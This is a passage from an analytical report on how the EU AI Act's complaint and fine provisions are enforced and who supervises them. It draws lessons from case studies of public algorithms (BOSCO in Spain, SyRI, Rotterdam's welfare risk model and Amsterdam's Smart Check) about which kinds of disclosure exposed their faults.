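Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be personally affected, so a consumer group can complain about a bank on behalf of all its customers. This right comes on top of existing legal remedies (Recital 170). The EU's whistle-blower directive protects employees who report breaches. That protection could matter more than any audit technique, because an employee may know that the bank shows inspectors a different model from the one it uses.

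The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 doesn't give the complainant a right to a decision or even a reply by a certain date. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must tell people how their complaint is progressing, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

Whether an authority can fine a company for breaching Article 86 depends on who supervises the company. Article 99(4) lists the duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The list covers deployers' duties under Article 26, including the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is in use, but not the right to an explanation under Article 86. However, Article 99(1) requires member states to set effective penalties for any infringement of the Act. A breach of Article 86 should have consequences in every member state, but each state decides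 what they are and may choose warnings or other non-monetary measures.

The AI Office has broader powers. Under the Omnibus, it can fine companies within its remit up to the same €15 million or 3% for breaching any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". The table shows the result, assuming Article 86 applies.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| A bank gives false reasons for a fully automated refusal | €20 million or 4% of turnover, under the GDPR |
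| An employer uses another company's hiring tool, a recruiter decides, and the employer refuses to explain | Whatever national law provides |
| A company ranks its own job applicants with a tool built on its own general-purpose model, and refuses to explain | €15 million or 3%, from the AI Office |
| A company gives a national authority misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% |

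The GDPR fine in the first row is capped at the higher of the two amounts for companies of every size. The AI Act caps fines at the higher amount for large companies, but at the lower amount for small and medium-sized ones. A firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000 where the Act's limit is 3%. Each member state also decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined, so a welfare office that gives a claimant no explanation might face no fine.

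EU law sets a specific fine for misleading the authority (fourth row), but leaves each state to decide what happens to an employer that misleads the applicant (second row). Authorities can still use the fine to enforce honest explanations. If an inspector formally asks the employer to confirm the reasons it gave the applicant, a false answer is subject to that fine.

The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on companies that refuse an inspection or ignore an order, and it must publish its decisions on breaches, naming the company. Other applicants could then learn that a tool they had encountered was faulty.

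### Who will do the checking

An authority needs staff with the right skills to use these powers. Inspecting a single scoring system might require an engineer to run the model, a statistician to design the sample and a lawyer who knows discrimination law. The same authority may also be responsible for software that grades exams or allocates shifts.

Member states were supposed to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but some were late. The countries that moved early took different approaches. Spain created a new agency for AI supervision, AESIA, in A Coruña. Denmark gave the leading role to its existing Agency for Digital Government, and Italy made its cybersecurity agency the main market surveillance authority. A new agency can hire specialists for the job, while an existing one already has inspectors and legal procedures but may have other priorities.

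The Act requires states to give their authorities adequate staff and money, and to report on this to the Commission every two years, but it sets no minimum number of staff. The Omnibus provides for "adequate resources" for the AI Office, subject to the EU's budget procedure, and the recitals call for enough permanent employees with technical expertise. The new powers will add to those employees' work, because national authorities can ask the AI Office to investigate a company, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will.

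Authorities can share some of the work. The Act provides for joint investigations of systems that pose a serious risk in several countries, and for EU testing facilities that advise national authorities. States can also pay for help from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. A small country could therefore have a scoring system tested without employing its own machine-learning engineers, though its authority would still need someone who knows what to ask for.

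The Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI), UNESCO and the European Commission started a joint project in 2023 to prepare authorities to supervise AI. They planned a survey of how authorities in Europe and elsewhere do this, examples of good practice for specific problems, and training for officials. Such material can save the 27 EU countries from each having to work out how to inspect a hiring tool, but authorities still need enough staff to carry out the inspections.

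Authorities can't yet enforce most of the duties that matter to applicants. Until December 2027, no authority can use the AI Act to penalise a scoring company for an inadequate technical file or a bank for failing to keep logs. For now, cases under the Act can concern the banned practices, the Article 50 notices and marks, and general-purpose models. A person who wants an authority to act on a bad explanation today has better prospects under the GDPR, which was the basis for the €492,000 fine over automatically rejected credit card applications.

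## What was learned when public algorithms were opened to outsiders?

Authorities can't yet use the AI Act to inspect welfare software, but journalists, campaign groups and courts have been examining such software for years. In one Spanish and three Dutch cases, their access ranged from none to a complete model with its training data.

### BOSCO: simple rules, kept secret

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. People apply to their electricity company, which checks their entitlement with BOSCO, a program owned by the ministry for ecological transition. Tahirí Moreno (2025) explains in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública* that the companies formally refused applications but relied on BOSCO's result. BOSCO gave no reasons, and applicants had no chance to put their case before they were rejected. They could only complain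 to the consumer services afterwards.

BOSCO applies conditions that people wrote and doesn't learn from data. The conditions are supposed to reproduce the criteria in a public decree. A competent programmer could follow them line by line, so the program was hard to understand only because it was kept secret.

Rejected applicants began contacting Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public bodies. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, by the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), recounts the case of one of them, a widowed pensioner who had applied under the means test. Her status entitled her to the discount even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO automatically rejected her application. A program would produce this result if it was meant to check whether an applicant meets either of two conditions, but stopped when the first one failed.

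One sentence of explanation would probably have been enough to expose this error. If the refusal had included the words "your income is over the limit", the pensioner or an adviser could have answered that the limit didn't apply to her. But she would not have learned from that sentence how many other people BOSCO had wrongly refused.

That number is still unknown. In *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), Civio reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, although the previous government had expected 2.5 million. FSFE's figures, which are either later or counted differently, are nearly 1.5 million approved households out of an estimated 4.5 million that met the criteria. Neither pair measures the software's mistakes, because Civio also blamed the complicated procedure and the lack of information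 about rejections for the shortfall.

Civio asked the ministry in September 2018 for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry didn't reply, but in February 2019 Spain's transparency council granted access to everything except the code. Civio has published case files in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, including the ministry's use cases and its functional analysis, which sets out what the program should do. Civio reported significant errors in 2019, long before any court let it see the code.

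### What the Supreme Court decided

Two lower courts sided with the ministry. The opening part of the Spanish Supreme Court's judgment (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025) reproduces their reasoning. They held that intellectual property law protected the code, and relied on a report by a government IT official who warned that attackers could search the code for weaknesses the ministry didn't know about, which would make an attack hard to notice. The intruders might reach data on applicants' income, disabilities or experience of domestic violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

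The government's lawyer also argued that BOSCO was merely a tool within an administrative procedure. On this view, a refusal's lawfulness depends on whether it follows the decree, and courts can check that without reading the software. This is a fair point about a single refusal, if the applicant knows enough to challenge it.

On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code. According to Civio's account of the ruling, the judges gave weight to BOSCO's automatic decisions, its failure to give reasons and its "multiplier effect", meaning that an error in the code harms every applicant in the same position, rather than just one, as when an official misreads a form.

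The Court found that the government had claimed a potential harm to its intellectual property without explaining what the harm would be. Protection is also weaker when the state itself owns the program and doesn't sell it. A company that had licensed BOSCO to the ministry would therefore have had a better argument, which matters because public bodies buy much of their software.

The judges took the security risk more seriously. They accepted that disclosure can create risks, but held that developers can generally foresee these and design the program accordingly. The lower courts had accepted the experts' warnings without questioning them or weighing them against the public interest. If a general warning were enough, no citizen could obtain the code of any government program. The Court added that the rules in the program are separate from the applicants' personal data, and that outside scrutiny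 can also uncover weaknesses, though it called this benefit just as hypothetical as the risks.

Civio believes that the ruling applies to any public algorithm that affects citizens. Tahirí Moreno thinks the Court decided only about BOSCO's code, though its reasoning will influence other cases. The Court wrote that transparency "may" require access to source code. The next test concerns software that the Madrid region uses to draw lots for the panels that select civil servants. The appellant in that case is the transparency council, which had refused Civio the BOSCO code.

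Tahirí Moreno also thinks the Court got a basic fact wrong, because nobody needs the code to find out whether a program misapplies a rule. A good argument for this is that the decree determines the right answer for every applicant, so a tester can invent applicants and compare BOSCO's answers with the law. If entitlement depended on ten yes-or-no facts, 1,024 invented applicants would cover every combination. (No such test exists for a credit score, since no law determines the right score.) But Civio had no way to run BOSCO. A public test version might have served Civio as well as the code and worried the security experts less. At the hearing, Civio had asked, as a fallback, for only the part of the code that determines entitlement.

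### After the ruling

The government still hadn't delivered the code at the end of 2025, according to Civio's annual management report, which lists enforcing the judgment as an aim for 2026. The delay is not unusual in Spain. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that central government had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 at regional and local level.

In August 2026 the Digital Freedom Fund, which finances court cases on digital rights, announced a €25,000 grant to Civio. According to Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, Civio will file new requests about algorithms in social security and employment services, record the arguments agencies use to resist, and choose two or three cases for court. No analysis of BOSCO's code seems to have appeared yet. Everything outsiders know about BOSCO's faults comes from complaints and the documents Civio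 obtained without winning in court.

### Would the AI Act cover BOSCO?

Tahirí Moreno says that Article 86 gives rejected applicants nothing, because BOSCO is not an AI system. Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the BOSCO ruling, uses a broader concept of AI in *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública* (June 2026). The text treats "symbolic AI", which works from rules that people have written, as a branch of AI alongside machine learning.

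The Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and recital 12 excludes systems that automatically carry out operations under rules defined solely by people. Expert systems that reason from written rules may still qualify, but BOSCO appears only to check a fixed list of conditions, so Tahirí Moreno is probably right.

Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to essential benefits. If the ministry had trained a neural network instead of using BOSCO, the network would probably be high-risk and would need a technical file, logs and an entry in the EU register. A plain program needs none of these, even if it wrongly refuses a pensioner the same benefit. The GDPR fills part of the gap because its right to an explanation applies to automated decisions whatever the technology. An applicant could also use the *SCHUFA* judgment to argue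 that BOSCO's result is itself the decision, since the electricity companies rely on it so heavily.

### SyRI: a system nobody could check

The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for welfare and tax fraud in particular neighbourhoods. Public bodies supplied data on residents from up to 17 categories, including work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing. An intermediary organisation replaced the names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. It then restored the identities of those who matched, and analysts at the ministry of social affairs decided which of them to name in a risk report as worth investigating.

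A coalition of civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued the state. Neither the plaintiffs nor the judges saw the risk model. The government refused to disclose it or its indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI was not a self-learning system.

The District Court of The Hague ruled on 5 February 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, but found that the law was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. Without access to the model, they couldn't check the government's description of how it worked. They also saw a risk of discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. The government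 didn't appeal, and SyRI ended.

The court held, in effect, that the state must be able to show that SyRI's safeguards work, and that residents need not prove the opposite about a system they can't see. It did not establish that SyRI was biased or inaccurate. In BOSCO, the Spanish court ordered disclosure, whereas the Dutch government had to give up SyRI but kept its workings secret.

Individual explanations could have helped few people, because most would never have known to ask for one. The law didn't require the state to tell residents that it had analysed their data, or to notify those included in a risk report. A similar problem could arise under Article 86, which applies to decisions. An agency could argue that choosing someone for a home visit is not yet a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The Hague court's reasoning could be used against that argument, because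 the court found that a risk report in itself significantly affected a person's private life.

### Rotterdam: the whole model

From 2017 to 2021 the city of Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the rules, and investigated people near the top. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent a long time requesting the system's files. The city first released the code and documentation, and eventually the trained model. Some of the evaluation files also contained the training data, which the city had not meant to disclose. Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* published their findings in March 2023.

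The model was a gradient boosting machine, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The city had trained it on 12,707 past investigations. It had 500 trees and used 315 inputs, including age, sex, children, past relationships, knowledge of Dutch and caseworkers' subjective impressions of people.

The reporters ran the model on invented recipients and varied their characteristics to see how the scores changed. Women generally got higher risk scores than otherwise identical men. Being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch also tended to raise the score. Language can be a proxy for ethnic origin, so the model could disadvantage migrants even though nobody had written a rule against them. Rotterdam's audit office had warned about this proxy effect in 2021, and the city suspended the system that year.

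Other faults came from the data. The training records didn't separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, so the model could learn to pick out people who find forms difficult. Caseworkers' written remarks became a yes or no for whether a remark existed, so praise could count the same way as criticism.

A truthful letter might have exposed that last fault. If a claimant read that her caseworker's remark had raised her score, and knew that the remark was favourable, she would have had an obvious objection. But the remark would have had to be among the few inputs, out of 315, that the letter listed. She could also have learned from the letter that her poor Dutch counted against her, but not that the model ranked women above comparable men. To discover that, she would have needed the score of a man with the same file, which the reporters could produce because they had the model.

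### Smart Check: explainable, tested and abandoned

Amsterdam knew about Rotterdam's problems and tried to avoid them. Its Smart Check system was designed to flag welfare applications that deserved a closer look. In June 2025, Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the project. The city had given them access to versions of the model and data on its performance.

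The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable additive model, and gave it only 15 inputs, such as earlier benefit applications, assets and the number of addresses on file. The inputs did not include sex, nationality or age. A caseworker could see exactly how much each input contributed to an applicant's score, so Smart Check came close to what Rudin recommends for such decisions.

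The developers measured bias by comparing, across groups, how often the model flagged people whose applications turned out to be in order.

| Stage | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| First version, on past cases | People without Dutch nationality |
| After reweighting, on past cases | The gap by nationality had largely closed |
| Live pilot, 2023 | Dutch nationals and women |

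*Reweighting* makes some past cases count more than others during training, to offset imbalances in the records. It worked on the old cases, but the bias reversed when the city tried the model on new applicants. One possible reason is that the people who applied in 2023 differed from those the city had investigated earlier. Chance may also have contributed, since the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. Even if these had split into two equal groups, with a fifth of one group flagged, a comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about 6 percentage points or more.

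Smart Check also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city dropped it after the pilot. A council that represents welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start for treating applicants as suspects, an objection that better explanations would not have answered.

Every applicant in the pilot could in principle have received a complete and faithful explanation, but none of those explanations would have revealed the bias. A woman would have been told, correctly, that her assets and earlier applications had raised her score. The city found the bias only when it compared error rates across groups, which it could do because it knew applicants' sex and nationality, even though the model didn't use them.

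### Which evidence exposed which fault

| System | Main fault or problem | What brought it to light | Would a truthful individual explanation have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSCO | Refused people who met the legal criteria | Complaints and technical documents | Probably, for that applicant |
| SyRI | Nobody outside could verify it | The government's refusal in court | No, because people didn't know of it |
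| Rotterdam | Scored women, parents and people with poor Dutch as riskier | Tests on the model itself | Only in part |
| Rotterdam | Mixed up mistakes with fraud, and praise with criticism | Training data and documentation | Rarely |
| Smart Check | Wrongly flagged some groups more often | Outcome statistics from the pilot | No |

Complaints worked for BOSCO because refused applicants know they have lost something and may know they were entitled to it. Complaints work badly for fraud detection because people under investigation can't tell whether a model, a neighbour's tip or a random check led to it, and people the model fails to flag have no reason to complain.

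Source code, the subject of a seven-year lawsuit in Spain, has so far exposed very little. The code of a program like BOSCO contains every rule. In Rotterdam, the code showed how the city had trained its model, but reporters needed the trained model itself to find out who got high scores. The trained parameters were the most useful item in Rotterdam, yet neither UNESCO's paragraph 39 nor the AI Act's rules on access for authorities mentions them. The Act leaves access to code until last, which fits these cases fairly well.

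Outcome statistics require the least disclosure. A city can publish how often it wrongly flags men and women without revealing its model's inputs. But the city produces the figures itself, and they show a gap without showing its cause. If Amsterdam had published its three rounds of results but kept the model secret, outsiders would have learned about the bias but not whether the measurements were right.

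### Would claimants game the rules?

The Dutch government's main argument for keeping SyRI secret was that fraudsters could adapt if they knew its indicators. This argument has some merit, because some indicators are easy to manipulate. Suppose a welfare office flags everyone who has registered at more than three addresses in two years. A fraudster who learns this can stop registering moves. The office then catches fewer fraudsters but still visits honest people who moved four times.

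The strength of the argument depends on the input. Claimants can't change their age to lower a risk score, and few would have children or give them up to do so. If an indicator is undeclared income and people respond by declaring it, publication has achieved what the office wanted. The argument is weakest for BOSCO, whose criteria are already in a public decree. Anyone who arranges their affairs to meet those criteria is entitled to the discount, and checking tax records protects against lying about income better than hiding the code does.

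Authorities also have options between secrecy and full publication. They can list the inputs but withhold the weights and the threshold, or show everything to a court or auditor in confidence, as the Court of Justice requires for disputed trade secrets. Rotterdam released its model after it had stopped using it, when people could no longer game it. This timing protects the authority well, but the release came too late for the people the model had already selected.

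The four cases contain no evidence that claimants gamed a published model. This is only weak evidence that publication is safe, since SyRI and the Rotterdam model were secret while in use and Smart Check never got beyond a pilot. An office could test for gaming by checking a random sample of the people its model rates as low-risk, before and after it publishes the indicators. If the share with irregularities rose from 5% to 10%, the office would need about 430 checks in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.
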